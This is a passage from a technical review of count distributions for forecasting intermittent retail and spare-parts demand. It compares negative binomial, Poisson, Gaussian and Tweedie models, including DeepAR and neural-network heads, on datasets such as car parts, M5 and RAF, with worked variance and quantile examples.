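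The negative binomial head became well known through DeepAR, a recurrent network that Salinas, Flunkert and Gasthaus (2017) designed for demand forecasting at Amazon and that Jeon and Seong later adapted for M5. In each period, the network combines its internal state and the sales from the previous period with known variables such as the price or the time of year. From these it computes a mean μ and the inverse of *r*, both through softplus. The variance is μ + μ²/*r*, but *r* can change every period, so the variance doesn't have to follow either of the usual conventions for how it grows with the mean. Salinas and colleagues chose these two parameters because training converged fastest with them.

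DeepAR also has a simple way to handle stock-outs. The network needs last week's demand as an input, but nobody can observe that demand if the shelf was empty. Salinas and colleagues propose filling the gap with a random draw from the model's forecast and leaving that week out of the likelihood. This avoids a spiral in which a stock-out lowers the forecast, which reduces the next order and causes another stock-out.

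### Why counts can't simply be divided by their average

A network trained on many products must handle very different sales volumes. Salinas and colleagues plotted the average weekly sales of 500,000 Amazon items and found roughly a power law over several orders of magnitude. Grouping such items by volume does not help much, because each group is still skewed. The network's internal functions respond well only to inputs within a limited range, so forecasters divide each series by a typical value *s* to put them all on a similar scale.

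A rescaled Tweedie variable still has a Tweedie distribution, so the forecaster can divide the sales by a scale factor *s* before training and multiply the sampled forecasts by *s* afterwards.

A negative binomial likelihood must be evaluated on the original counts, so only the network's inputs can be divided by the scale *s*, and its output parameters have to be scaled up to match. Damato and colleagues multiply (1 − *p*)/*p* by *s* and keep *r* fixed, which multiplies the mean by *s*.

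This doesn't produce the distribution that multiplying the samples would. Suppose that the network outputs a negative binomial with mean μ and size *r*, whose variance is μ + μ²/*r*. Multiplying every sample by *s* multiplies the variance by *s*²:

s²μ + s²μ²/r

Rescaling the parameters gives a new negative binomial with mean *s*μ and the same *r*. Its variance follows from the usual formula with *s*μ in place of μ:

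sμ + s²μ²/r

Only the first terms differ. Rescaling the parameters multiplies the variance from the changing rate by *s*², as for any rescaled quantity, but multiplies the Poisson variance only by *s*. The two results differ by *s*(*s* − 1)μ, so rescaling the parameters always gives the smaller variance when *s* is above 1.

The appendix by Damato and colleagues gives the variance of the multiplied samples as *s*²μ, which omits a factor of 1/*p*. This error can make the rescaled distribution appear wider than the multiplied samples when it is actually narrower. With μ = 3, *r* = 0.75 and *s* = 6, the correct variance is 540 for the multiplied samples and 450 for the rescaled distribution, but the printed formula gives 108 for the multiplied samples.

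DeepAR uses a third rule. Its scale is 1 plus the product's average sales. It multiplies the mean by *s* and also divides 1/*r* by √*s*, which gives a variance of

sμ + s^1.5 μ²/r.

The table applies the three rules to the same network output, a mean of 0.5 and *r* = 0.75, for products of different scale.

| Variance of the forecast | *s* = 1, mean 0.5 | *s* = 6, mean 3 | *s* = 100, mean 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
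| Multiply the samples | 0.83 | 30 | 8,333 |
| Rescale the mean, keep *r* | 0.83 | 15 | 3,383 |
| DeepAR's rule | 0.83 | 7.9 | 383 |

Multiplying the samples would be consistent across scales but wrong for counts. With *s* = 6, it would allow sales of only 0, 6, 12 and so on, and it would leave the probability of zero at 68%, compared with 30% in the rescaled distribution. The rescaled forecast correctly leaves out the extra Poisson variance, because a count with a higher mean has relatively less Poisson noise.

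The main drawback of rescaling is that it puts the mean on a common scale but not the shape, so the network's output no longer has the same meaning for every product. Two products with identical histories after division need different values of *r* to have the same relative spread. To reach the variance of 30 in the middle column, for example, the network would have to output *r* = 0.33 instead of 0.75, which it can do only if its inputs include information about the product's size.

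Under DeepAR's rule, the variance for high-demand products with the same network output grows with the 1.5th power of the scale, as it does for a Tweedie with ρ = 1.5. This assumption about how the shape changes is only a starting point for training, since the network can still adjust *r* for each product.

The choice of *s* also matters for sparse series. A product that sells twice a year has average weekly sales of about 0.04, so dividing by the average would turn a single sale into an input of 26. To avoid this, Damato and colleagues divide by the average of the non-zero values, and DeepAR adds 1 to the average. DeepAR also picks training examples with probability proportional to their scale, because training would otherwise rarely reach the few products with very high sales.

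### Simulating several periods ahead

The formulas for NEGBINES and TWEES give an exact distribution only for the coming period. After that, the mean depends on sales that haven't happened yet. In Damato, Zambon and Azzimonti's package, both models return a negative binomial or Tweedie distribution one step ahead and simulated values beyond it, using 10,000 paths by default (package manual, *Forecasting Models for Intermittent Time Series*, 2026).

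To simulate a path, the program draws next week's demand from the forecast, treats the draw as a real observation, updates the parameters, and draws the following week. DeepAR works the same way, feeding each draw back into the network. Snyder and colleagues work through one path for a part with Poisson demand, a forecast of 0.75 units a month and a smoothing weight of 0.1. The first draw is 0, which lowers the mean to 0.675. The second is 2, which raises it to 0.8075.

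They then use the path to choose a stock level. An order placed now arrives after two months, so current stock plus outstanding orders must cover three months of demand. If that total is 2.25 units, the first two months of this path use up 2 and leave 0.25 for the third month, when a customer wants 1. The fill rate is the share of demand that the shop meets immediately from stock. They calculate it over many such paths by dividing the average amount supplied in the third month by the average demand. The program raises the total until the fill rate reaches the target, 90% in the example, then rounds up to a whole unit.

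### Totals over a lead time

The stock calculation works only if each path stays in one piece, because demand in different weeks is correlated. In NEGBINES, a large draw in the first week raises the mean for every later week on the same path. Write V for the variance one week ahead, μ/*p*. In the undamped model, a surprise in the first of four weeks counts once in its own week and *w* times in each of the three that follow. A surprise in the second week carries over into two weeks, and so on. The variance of the four-week total is therefore

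V [(1 + 3w)² + (1 + 2w)² + (1 + w)² + 1].

With a mean of 3, *p* = 0.2 and *w* = 0.2, V is 15 and the four-week total has a variance of 104. The four weekly variances are 15, 15.6, 16.2 and 16.8, which add up to only 64. A program that kept the right distribution for each week but did not keep the draws from the same simulated path together would underestimate the standard deviation of the total by 22%.

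The Gaussian-process example shows the same effect. If the mean is equally likely to be 1.5 or 4.5 and stays there for four weeks, the variance of the four-week total is 96, of which 60 comes from weekly fluctuations and 6² = 36 from the uncertain mean. Adding the four weekly variances as if the weeks were independent gives only 69.

A shop also can't add up weekly quantiles to get the quantile for a longer period. With a constant mean of 3 and independent weeks, the 99% quantile is 18 units for one week and 36 for four weeks. Four times the weekly figure is 72, enough stock for four extreme weeks in a row. The correct procedure is to add up demand along each path first, then take the quantile of the totals.

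Salinas and colleagues tested how much the paths matter by shuffling DeepAR's simulated values within each week. This left every weekly distribution unchanged but removed the dependence between weeks. For totals over nine weeks of Amazon sales, the shuffled forecasts were less well calibrated, and their quantile loss at the 90% level was 10% higher.

Many newer networks, including the feed-forward ones that Damato and colleagues tested, output the parameters for all future periods in one pass instead of simulating paths. This is faster and suits separate forecasts for each period. But given those parameters, the draws for different weeks are independent, so summing them usually gives too narrow a distribution for the total. A shop that needs lead-time totals from such a network could train it on totals or add a model of the correlation between weeks.

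The number of paths limits how well a simulation can estimate high quantiles. Damato and colleagues drew 10,000 samples from the networks that forecast all periods at once. They drew only 200 paths from DeepAR and the other networks that feed each draw back in as an input, because these are slow to run. With 200 paths, two or three values determine the 99% quantile. The standard error of its level is 0.7 percentage points, so a nominal 99% quantile could easily be the 98% quantile. With 10,000 paths, the standard error is 0.1 points.

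In long simulations from the undamped model, the paths also eventually get stuck at zero. Each empty week multiplies the mean by 1 − *w*, which makes the next week more likely to be empty too. With *p* = 0.2, the probability of an empty week is e^(−0.402μ). Multiplying these probabilities over all future weeks gives a probability of e^(−0.402μ/w) that a path has no further sales. For *w* = 0.2, this is 0.2% at a mean of 3, but 13% at a mean of 1 and 37% at a mean of 0.5. The average over all paths stays at the original forecast, so as more paths get stuck at zero, average demand on the remaining paths must keep rising.

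A growing chance that demand stops permanently is realistic for a product near the end of its life, but not for a steady slow seller. The damped version prevents this by keeping the mean above zero. Snyder and colleagues still preferred the undamped version, which has fewer parameters and adapts to lasting changes in demand. Over a lead time of a few months, the two versions' forecasts probably differ little unless the forecast is already close to zero.

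## Evidence against Gaussian and Poisson assumptions

In 2010, Snyder and colleagues compared distributions while keeping the rest of the model the same to isolate the distribution's effect. They used monthly demand for car parts from a US manufacturer and tested the Poisson, the negative binomial and the hurdle-shifted Poisson, which adds one to a Poisson count in months with demand. They combined these distributions with three rules for the mean, which was static or updated by damped or undamped exponential smoothing.

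### Three distributions on 1,046 car parts

Snyder and colleagues kept 1,046 of the 2,509 parts with complete records. Each had demand in at least ten of the 51 months, including some in both the first 15 and the last 15. On average, these parts had demand every 2.5 months and a variance of 1.9 times the mean. The researchers fitted the models to the first 45 months and forecast the last six.

Two scores assess the whole forecast distribution. The log score is the logarithm of the forecast probability of the actual demand. The ranked probability score is the squared difference between the forecast cumulative distribution and the observed outcome, summed over all counts. It equals the quantile loss averaged over all levels from 0 to 1. The table gives improvements over the static Poisson as 100 times a difference in logarithms, which is roughly a percentage.

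| Improvement over static Poisson | Log score, one month ahead | Ranked probability score, one month ahead | Ranked probability score, six-month total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static hurdle-shifted Poisson | 12.0 | 9.5 | 1.7 |
| Static negative binomial | 14.5 | 13.7 | 11.1 |
| Damped Poisson | 10.9 | 16.7 | 33.0 |
| Damped hurdle-shifted Poisson | 16.9 | 21.8 | 34.1 |
| Damped negative binomial | 20.5 | 25.7 | 41.6 |
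| Undamped Poisson | 10.2 | 18.4 | 38.2 |
| Undamped hurdle-shifted Poisson | 17.2 | 22.7 | 37.1 |
| Undamped negative binomial | 20.1 | 26.9 | 44.2 |

The negative binomial was best under every rule for the mean. With a static mean, its log score was 14.5, which means it made the six test months about 16% more probable than the Poisson did, on a geometric average. Its lead over the Poisson shrank to about 10 when the mean could change over time. A static model treats slow changes in demand as random variation, so some of the overdispersion it finds comes from changes in the mean.

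Whether changing the distribution or smoothing the mean helps more depends on the score. Switching from a static Poisson to a static negative binomial improved the log score more than smoothing the Poisson's mean did, because the log score heavily penalises the Poisson for giving large counts almost no probability. For six-month totals, smoothing the mean gained at least 33 points, while changing the distribution gained only 11. A parts depot that uses a static Poisson model and orders for several months at a time should therefore start by updating the mean.

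Harvey and Fernandes's method, which ties *p* to the smoothing weight, improved the log score by 16.0 over the undamped Poisson. The negative binomial with a separately estimated *p* improved it by a little under twice as much, so the extra parameter was worthwhile.

Snyder and colleagues also used the Akaike criterion to select among all nine models for each part. This gave a Poisson for 34% of the parts, a negative binomial for 36% and a hurdle-shifted Poisson for 30%. The selected models improved the log score by 18.6, less than the 20.5 from using the damped negative binomial for every part. Selection probably often favored a Poisson because the 45 months of data did not yet include large orders. In such cases, an unnecessary dispersion parameter does little harm to the forecasts, but omitting a needed one can make them much worse.

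The parts in this experiment were only mildly overdispersed and relatively active. Snyder and colleagues had no data on costs or delivery times, so they did not test whether the better distributions would have saved money.

### Daily sales at two European retailers

Kolassa (2016) argued in *Evaluating Predictive Count Data Distributions in Retail Sales Forecasting* that series with low counts need forecasts of the entire discrete distribution. Kolassa illustrated this in a talk on the study, *Assessing predictive count data distributions* (2016), with a Poisson and a negative binomial (*r* = 0.2) that both have a mean of 0.4. Both distributions have the same best point forecasts, zero under absolute error and 0.4 under squared error. But the probability of selling more than three units is 0.08% for the Poisson and 2.6% for the negative binomial.

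The study used daily sales from two European retailers, with 1,000 series from each and forecasts up to 100 days ahead. The talk compares three methods. Two are regressions, one Poisson and one negative binomial, that both use weekday, price, trend and Christmas as explanatory variables. The third assumes no parametric distribution. Its forecast for next Friday, for example, is the distribution of sales on past Fridays.

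Kolassa checked whether the forecast probabilities were right on average. If they are, and demand is continuous, the forecast probability of selling no more than the observed amount should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. With counts, this probability rises in jumps, so the method draws a random number between the probability of selling fewer units than observed and the probability of selling at most that many. If too many of these numbers are close to 1, the forecast's upper tail is too short. Under the running example's negative binomial, with *r* = 0.75, a week with no sales gives a number between 0 and 0.30, and a week with 12 sales gives one between 0.958 and 0.967. Under a Poisson with the same mean, the week with 12 sales gives a number above 0.9999.

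The Poisson regression clearly failed this test at both retailers because it did not capture the overdispersion. The negative binomial regression did about as well as the past weekday sales. All three methods gave too little probability to high sales, so the negative binomial's tail was better than the Poisson's but still too short.

Although the negative binomial regression tied with the distribution of past sales on this test, it could still have had a lower quantile loss if it predicted which Fridays would be busy. The test measures only whether the probabilities are right on average, so the distribution of past Fridays can pass it without accounting for price cuts.

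Kolassa's experiments also included the undamped negative binomial model that had done well on car parts. According to de Rezende and colleagues, it performed poorly, and Kolassa attributed this to its lack of causal factors. Daily shop sales have a weekday pattern that monthly demand for car parts doesn't, and a suitable distribution can't make up for a mean that ignores that pattern.

### Gaussian and negative binomial networks in 2017

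Salinas and colleagues compared DeepAR with two simpler versions of the same recurrent network, one with a Gaussian output and one with a negative binomial output. They tested all three on 1,046 car parts, apparently the same ones as above, and on two sets of weekly sales at Amazon. The table gives the quantile loss for single periods relative to an earlier method, which was the undamped negative binomial model for the car parts and one of Amazon's own state-space models for the Amazon sales.

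| Relative quantile loss, lower is better | Gaussian network | Negative binomial network | DeepAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car parts, median | 1.56 | 1.00 | 1.01 |
| Car parts, 90% quantile | 1.04 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| 39,700 Amazon products, median | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| 39,700 Amazon products, 90% quantile | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.57 |
| 534,884 Amazon products, median | 1.14 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 534,884 Amazon products, 90% quantile | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.91 |

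Salinas and colleagues conclude from the Gaussian network's weaker results that a count distribution is important, but the networks also differed in how they scaled and sampled the data. The Gaussian network divided each series by its scale, the simple negative binomial network did not, and DeepAR scaled the series and trained more often on products with high sales. On the Amazon data, where sales volumes vary enormously, these differences could easily matter more than the choice of distribution.

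The car parts data give the clearest comparison because their volumes are more alike. The simple negative binomial network and DeepAR performed similarly on this dataset, so scaling and sampling mattered little there. The Gaussian network's loss was 56% higher than the negative binomial network's at the median but 5% higher at the 90th percentile.

The running example, with mean 3 and variance 15, helps explain this pattern. The median is 3 under the Gaussian and 2 under the negative binomial. The 90% quantile is 8 units under both, but the 99% quantile is 12 under the Gaussian and 18 under the negative binomial. A Gaussian does best on skewed counts near the 90% level. The experiment therefore shows that a symmetric distribution forecasts the median badly, but it hardly tests the upper quantiles that matter most for safety stock.

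DeepAR had a clearer advantage for longer totals. On the larger Amazon dataset, its loss at the 90% level for twelve-week totals was 1.00, compared with 1.23 for the Gaussian network. These recurrent networks were small by current standards, so the results are better treated as historical evidence for count outputs than as a guide to how today's networks would rank.

### Seven count distributions on the Walmart data

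Ziel ran the broadest comparison of count distributions, using the last two years of M5 sales for individual products in individual stores. Every parameter of every distribution had the same list of explanatory variables and the same kind of lasso penalty, so this comparison isolates the effect of the distribution better than the DeepAR comparison does.

Besides the Poisson, negative binomial and zero-inflated Poisson, Ziel tested four less common distributions. The geometric is a negative binomial with *r* fixed at 1, and the Waring is a beta-negative binomial with *r* fixed at 1, so it has a power-law tail. The generalised Poisson and the double Poisson add a dispersion parameter to the Poisson in different ways. The benchmark was ARIMA, a linear time-series model that usually assumes Gaussian errors. It had been the best benchmark in the competition's probabilistic forecasting track.

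| Distribution | Average quantile loss | Compared with ARIMA | Share of products where it fitted best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative binomial | 0.2105 | 8.4% lower | 35.5% |
| Poisson | 0.2112 | 8.1% lower | 0.1% |
| Generalised Poisson | 0.2116 | 7.9% lower | 29.2% |
| Zero-inflated Poisson | 0.2220 | 3.4% lower | 5.7% |
| Geometric | 0.2233 | 2.9% lower | 0% |
| Waring | 0.2386 | 3.8% higher | 29.6% |
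| Double Poisson | 0.2388 | 3.9% higher | 0% |
| Best-fitting distribution for each cluster | 0.2058 | 10.5% lower | |

The last column uses the Hannan–Quinn criterion, which penalises extra parameters more than Akaike's criterion and less than the Bayesian one. Using it to choose a distribution for each of the 100 product clusters reduced the loss by another 2% compared with using the negative binomial for all of them. The best competition entries beat ARIMA by about 12% at this level, so Ziel's linear models came close to them without using prices, holidays or food-assistance days.

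Choosing a distribution helped here but not on the car parts, probably because Ziel had much more data for each choice. A median cluster has 28 products in ten stores over two years, or about 200,000 daily observations, compared with 45 months for one car part. Selection can benefit even from a distribution that does poorly when used for every product. The Waring did worse than ARIMA when used that way, but fitted best for almost 30% of products.

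Ziel concludes that no distribution is best for all products. According to *Dynamic Stochastic Inventory Management in E-Grocery Retailing* (2022), Ulrich and colleagues similarly found in 2021 that the best way to estimate the demand distribution for an online grocer varied with the product, the weekday and other features.

Ziel also infers from the zero-inflated Poisson's share that only about 6% of the products have significant zero inflation that overdispersion cannot explain. This estimate is rough because neither the zero-inflated Poisson nor the plain negative binomial would suit a product with both extra zeros and overdispersed sales.

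The 8% improvement over ARIMA is not due to the distribution alone either, because Ziel's models learned from many products at once and used average sales of other products and stores as inputs, while the ARIMA benchmark did neither.

### Why the Poisson came so close

Two results are puzzling. The Poisson fitted best for almost no products, yet its average loss was only 0.3% higher than the negative binomial's. The geometric fitted the data better than the Poisson by Ziel's criterion, but its quantile loss was 6% higher.

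Much of the explanation is that the competition averaged scores over nine quantile levels, from 0.5% to 99.5%, and only two of them, 97.5% and 99.5%, are far into the upper tail. Ziel reports that the main improvement over ARIMA came at the 50% and 75% levels, where a Poisson can do nearly as well as a negative binomial.

Suppose daily sales follow a negative binomial with mean 1 and variance 2. One forecaster uses this distribution and another uses a Poisson with the same mean. The table gives each forecaster's quantile and expected loss.

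| Level | Poisson quantile | Negative binomial quantile | Poisson loss | Negative binomial loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 75% | 2 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 83.5% | 2 | 2 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 97.5% | 3 | 5 | 0.35 | 0.26 |
| 99.5% | 4 | 7 | 0.16 | 0.08 |

At the three lowest levels (0.5%, 2.5% and 16.5%), both forecast zero and have the same loss. At 50% and 75%, their quantiles differ but their expected losses are exactly equal. The Poisson is worse at only two of the nine levels, with a loss 33% higher at 97.5% and about twice as high at 99.5%. Averaged over all nine levels, its loss is only 4% higher.

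The competition scores of de Rezende and colleagues show the same imbalance on real data. Their loss was 0.332 at the median, 0.061 at the 97.5% level and 0.017 at the 99.5% level. The two highest levels made up 5% of their total loss over the nine levels. Doubling the loss at 99.5% would have raised their overall score by about 1%. These figures also include total sales of departments and stores, so the share for individual products may differ somewhat.

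The 0.3% gap in Ziel's experiment is even smaller than the 4% gap in the example. Perhaps the explanatory variables removed much of the overdispersion, leaving a variance less than twice the mean for most products. Errors in the negative binomial's estimated variance may also have made it somewhat less accurate at the central levels. An average loss isn't enough to distinguish these explanations or to show that the two distributions are equally good for stock control.

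For a shop that restocks every day and can't carry units over, the quantile loss at the right level is proportional to the cost of its stock decision. If a missed sale costs 199 times as much as a leftover unit, the right level is 99.5%, and the Poisson forecaster's costs in the example would be about double the negative binomial forecaster's. If a missed sale costs 3 times as much, the level is 75% and the two forecasters' costs are equal.

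### First for single products in the M5 competition

The negative binomial entry by de Rezende and colleagues came sixth of 909 in the M5 track for probabilistic forecasts, with a loss of 0.162 against the winner's 0.154. It came first for individual products in individual stores, where 73% of the series were intermittent in the narrow sense and another 17% were lumpy. Its loss at that level was 0.264, 13% below the ARIMA benchmark's and 12% below exponential smoothing's.

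The model is close to the undamped negative binomial that Snyder and colleagues used. Its main addition is a set of seasonal factors that multiply the smoothed mean. De Rezende and colleagues built these factors by hand for each department in each store. The factors covered weekdays, months, days of the month, the dates when households received food-assistance benefits, and events such as Easter and the Super Bowl. That left only three values to estimate for each product: a smoothing weight, a dispersion and a final level for the mean.

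This result shows that a simple local model with a negative binomial distribution can compete with large machine-learning systems. It cannot show how much of the success came from the distribution, because the entry's seasonal factors also differed from those of its rivals. The factors clearly contributed a great deal, since the entry's loss was 49% below ARIMA's even for the total sales of all products. Counts are large and zeros are rare in that series, so a count distribution can explain little of the improvement. Measuring the negative binomial's own contribution would require a version with the same factors and another distribution.

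The advantage was smallest for each product's sales summed over all stores, where the entry beat ARIMA by 6% and exponential smoothing by 2%. De Rezende and colleagues forecast these totals by adding simulated sales from different stores as if they were independent. If a product's sales rise and fall together across stores, the forecast distribution of the total will be too narrow, even if the distribution for each store is right.

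However, De Rezende and colleagues report that Svetunkov and Boylan's 2017 models, which forecast demand sizes and periods with demand separately, did better than the undamped negative binomial without seasonal factors. They attribute this to those models' larger number of parameters, four to six per series.

### Accuracy and stock performance can disagree

*Comparing spare parts demand forecasting methods* (Hasani, 2023) measured forecast accuracy and stock performance on four industrial and four simulated datasets. Quantile regression, which estimates a quantile directly, was the most accurate method overall. Willemain's method, which simulates future demand by resampling past demand, had the best overall stock performance. For lumpy demand, a recurrent network had better stock performance than Willemain's method, although the network's accuracy was unremarkable.

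The comparison did not include a Poisson or negative binomial model, so it does not show which distribution leads to the lowest stock costs. It does show that ranking forecasts by accuracy may not give the same order as ranking them by stock costs. A useful test would use the same mean forecasts with Gaussian, Poisson and negative binomial distributions, place orders based on each, and count the missed sales and unsold units over a realistic delivery time.

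### Where simpler assumptions are enough

A Gaussian works well for large totals. If demand for each of 100 independent products has mean 3 and variance 15, total demand has mean 300 and variance 1,500. The 99% quantile of the total is 390 under a Gaussian and about 397 under the exact negative binomial, a difference of 2%. For a single product, the Gaussian's 99% quantile is 12 units, a third below the negative binomial's 18.

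A Poisson does not improve in the same way, because adding independent products leaves the ratio of variance to mean at five. A Poisson with mean 300 therefore still has too small a variance, and its 99% quantile is only about 341. *A Bayesian Approach for Predicting Food and Beverage Sales in Staff Canteens* (2020) points out that a Gaussian approximates a Poisson well when the mean is large. This justifies the Gaussian's shape but not the Poisson's variance. A forecaster of high-demand products should use a Gaussian with its own estimated variance. The canteen study also fits a negative binomial.

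The distribution also matters little for forecasts of the mean. On the car parts, the three static distributions had identical absolute errors because each forecast the sample average. With undamped smoothing, the Poisson's errors were slightly lower than the negative binomial's. Even a Gaussian can be adequate for forecasting the mean. One of the Gaussian models that Damato and colleagues tested tied for second place on squared error for the RAF parts, though it ranked near the bottom on most quantiles.

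A Poisson is enough when the variance is close to the mean. *Stochastic Predictive Analytics for Stocks in the Newsvendor Problem* (2025) proposes using a negative binomial if the sample variance is above the mean, a binomial if it is below, and a Poisson only if the two are equal. The two are almost never exactly equal in real samples, so this rule would practically never choose a Poisson, even for Poisson data. With 45 months of Poisson demand, the ratio of sample variance to mean would typically lie between about 0.6 and 1.4. A wrong choice within this range makes little difference. At a mean of 3 and a ratio of 1.4, the 99% quantile is 9 units under a negative binomial and 8 under a Poisson.

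For very sparse series, quantiles of past demand can do as well as a fitted model up to a fairly high level. On the RAF parts, where 90% of months have no demand, Damato and colleagues found a scaled loss of 0.400 for past quantiles and 0.407 for the smoothed negative binomial at the 97.5% level. At the 99.5% level, the negative binomial did better, with a loss of 0.215 against 0.234. With at most 72 months of training data, the past 99.5% quantile was practically the largest order so far, and only a fitted distribution could allow for a larger one.

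Snyder and colleagues excluded most of the slowest car parts from their experiment. They note that for a part that sells one or two units a year, the decision is often whether to stock one unit or to stock none and place a special order when a customer asks. That decision depends mainly on the probability of any demand during the delivery time and hardly at all on the length of the tail.

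## Tweedie against negative binomial on real demand

Three studies, all by Damato and colleagues at the IDSIA institute in Lugano, compare the Tweedie directly with the negative binomial on real demand. In the study with Gaussian processes and the one with neural networks, the Tweedie usually has the lower loss at the 99% quantile. In the third, with exponential smoothing, neither distribution is better overall.

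### Gaussian processes on 39,752 series

In the peer-reviewed journal article *Forecasting intermittent time series with Gaussian Processes and Tweedie likelihood* (2025), Damato and colleagues fitted two Gaussian-process models to every series in five datasets, one with a negative binomial likelihood and one with a Tweedie likelihood. The table gives both models' scaled quantile losses.

| Dataset | 90%, neg. binomial | 90%, Tweedie | 95%, neg. binomial | 95%, Tweedie | 99%, neg. binomial | 99%, Tweedie |
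|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M5 | 1.29 | 1.26 | 1.19 | 1.16 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| Online retail | 2.23 | 2.20 | 2.25 | 2.23 | 3.22 | 2.98 |
| Auto | 1.42 | 1.42 | 1.65 | 1.62 | 2.45 | 2.56 |
| Carparts | 1.16 | 1.13 | 1.17 | 1.19 | 1.65 | 1.56 |
| RAF | 1.12 | 1.14 | 1.24 | 1.26 | 2.21 | 2.09 |

At the 99% level, the Tweedie's loss was 7% lower than the negative binomial's on online retail, 5% lower on Carparts and RAF, equal on M5 and 4% higher on Auto. For the Tweedie on Carparts, the paper gives a loss of 1.56 in its main results and 1.59 in a later comparison, both below the negative binomial's 1.65. At the median, the two models' losses never differed by more than 0.01.

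Damato and colleagues also used the Brier score to evaluate the forecast probability that demand would be above zero. The score is the squared difference between that probability and what happened. The two models tied on four datasets, and the negative binomial was slightly better on Carparts, at 0.15 against 0.16. The Tweedie's advantage at high quantiles therefore doesn't come from better forecasts of whether there will be any demand.

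According to Damato and colleagues, the likelihood matters less for short series, where the Gaussian process's prior has more influence, and the Tweedie is generally ahead on the long series of M5 and online retail. This fits the results fairly well at the 90% and 95% levels but not at 99%, where the models tied on M5, which has the longest series, and the Tweedie won on Carparts, with 45 months of training data, and on RAF, with 72.

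Where the gap between the two models was largest, the negative binomial did no better than a simple benchmark, the 99% quantile of past demand. On online retail, the benchmark scored 3.02 and Willemain's resampling method scored 2.98. The negative binomial did worse than both, and the Tweedie only matched the resampling method. On RAF, the benchmark scored 2.12, again better than the negative binomial and worse than the Tweedie.

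### Neural networks with three outputs

In January 2026, Damato and colleagues released a larger comparison, which they later revised. They combined each of six neural networks with each of three distribution heads: the negative binomial, the hurdle-shifted negative binomial and the Tweedie. They trained every combination ten times from different random starting values on each of the five datasets, which together contain 42,174 series.

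Two small networks, TiDE and DLinear, were the most accurate. TiDE compresses a product's recent history into a short list of numbers and expands it into forecasts for all future periods. DLinear splits the history into a moving average and a remainder and applies a linear function to each. The table shows how much the scaled quantile loss changes when another head replaces the negative binomial. Negative numbers are improvements.

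| Change from the negative binomial head | M5 | Online retail | Auto | Carparts | RAF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TiDE, Tweedie, median | −0.01 | 0.01 | −0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| TiDE, Tweedie, 95% | −0.04 | 0.13 | −0.15 | 0.04 | −0.02 |
| TiDE, Tweedie, 99% | −0.13 | −0.97 | −0.23 | −0.24 | −0.23 |
| TiDE, hurdle-shifted, 99% | −0.09 | −0.39 | −0.55 | −0.01 | −0.05 |
| DLinear, Tweedie, 99% | −0.10 | −0.40 | −0.19 | −0.31 | −0.19 |
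| DLinear, hurdle-shifted, 99% | −0.09 | 0.92 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

The Tweedie improved both networks' forecasts of the 99% quantile on all five datasets. At this quantile, the Tweedie Gaussian process, which Damato and colleagues also ran here, scored 1.17 on M5 and 7.07 on online retail. TiDE's improvements were 9% to 16% of that model's scores, more than the Tweedie gained within the Gaussian processes.

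At lower quantiles, the results are mixed. With TiDE, the Tweedie was worse than the negative binomial at the 95% level on online retail and Carparts. With DLinear, it was worse about as often as it was better at levels below 99%. Damato and colleagues recommend TiDE with a Tweedie head for the highest quantiles. Otherwise, they recommend choosing the network and the head by testing them on held-out data at the quantiles that matter.

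Their significance tests treat the ten training runs as the sample. This accounts for the randomness of training, but every run forecasts the same products over the same final weeks. A significant difference therefore means that retraining would probably give the same ranking, but it is weak evidence that the ranking would hold in another year or another shop. The online-retail test covers only 14 days, so a few large orders may have determined its 99% scores.

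The Tweedie head also suits some networks better than others. On M5, the reported coefficients imply that switching from the negative binomial to the Tweedie lowered TiDE's average over all six scores by about 0.03. The same switch raised the average by about 0.05 for DeepAR and about 0.09 for PatchTST, a transformer. With a negative binomial head, both of these larger networks were about as good as TiDE, so on this dataset a forecaster who already uses one of them has no reason to switch to the Tweedie head.

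### Boosted trees that output a distribution

Damato and colleagues also trained LightGBM to output all the parameters of each of the three distributions. They tried 100 combinations of settings and kept the one with the lowest loss on validation data.

LightGBM's results were poor given the success of tree models in the M5 accuracy competition. Its accuracy varied widely between training runs, it was slow to train, and the small neural networks did better. With a Tweedie output, it failed numerically on M5, so there is no score for the combination of dataset and distribution with which tree models had succeeded in the competition. Damato and colleagues dropped LightGBM from the rest of the analysis.

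One handicap was that the software could not rescale the data, so the trees received raw counts and had to use the same splits for all sales volumes.

Raw counts may also explain the numerical failure. For unscaled counts, the Tweedie likelihood has a spurious peak as ρ and φ approach 1. This peak is in the same place for every product, so the trees could improve the likelihood of all products at once by moving towards it. Dividing each product's counts by a different number would move its peak to a different φ. This is only a guess, and it doesn't explain why LightGBM completed training on the other four datasets, which also contain counts. Replacing the density with probabilities over unit intervals would test the idea, because it would remove the peak.

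### Two smoothing models among eleven

Damato and colleagues' September 2026 benchmark, published with their R package, compares eleven local models on four datasets. It includes NEGBINES, which smooths the mean of a negative binomial, and TWEES, which smooths both the mean of a Tweedie and the probability of demand. Each model forecast two successive test periods for each series. The scores below use the package's own scaling, so they are much smaller than those above.

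| Dataset | Median, NEGBINES | Median, TWEES | 97.5%, NEGBINES | 97.5%, TWEES | 99.5%, NEGBINES | 99.5%, TWEES | 99.5%, best of eleven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto | 0.433 | 0.442 | 0.117 | 0.117 | 0.045 | 0.044 | 0.041 |
| Pasta | 0.403 | 0.407 | 0.135 | 0.136 | 0.051 | 0.053 | 0.050 |
| RAF | 0.316 | 0.316 | 0.407 | 0.406 | 0.215 | 0.221 | 0.209 |
| TinyM5 | 0.575 | 0.570 | 0.264 | 0.239 | 0.101 | 0.084 | 0.071 |

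NEGBINES and TWEES were both consistently among the best models. Across the six scores and four datasets, each beat the other ten times, and they tied four times. NEGBINES won on every score for Pasta, though never by more than 4%. TWEES won on five of the six scores for TinyM5, with a 17% lower loss at the 99.5% level.

That 17% is weaker evidence for the Tweedie than it looks. Damato and colleagues repeatedly removed the worst model until the remaining ones were statistically equivalent, and on TinyM5, which has 280 series, NEGBINES remained on every score. TWEES also came only fifth at the 99.5% level. A method that resamples past demands and the intervals between them came first, and the historical quantile came second with 0.078. Each product has more than 1,800 days of history, which contain enough large values to estimate this quantile without assuming a distribution.

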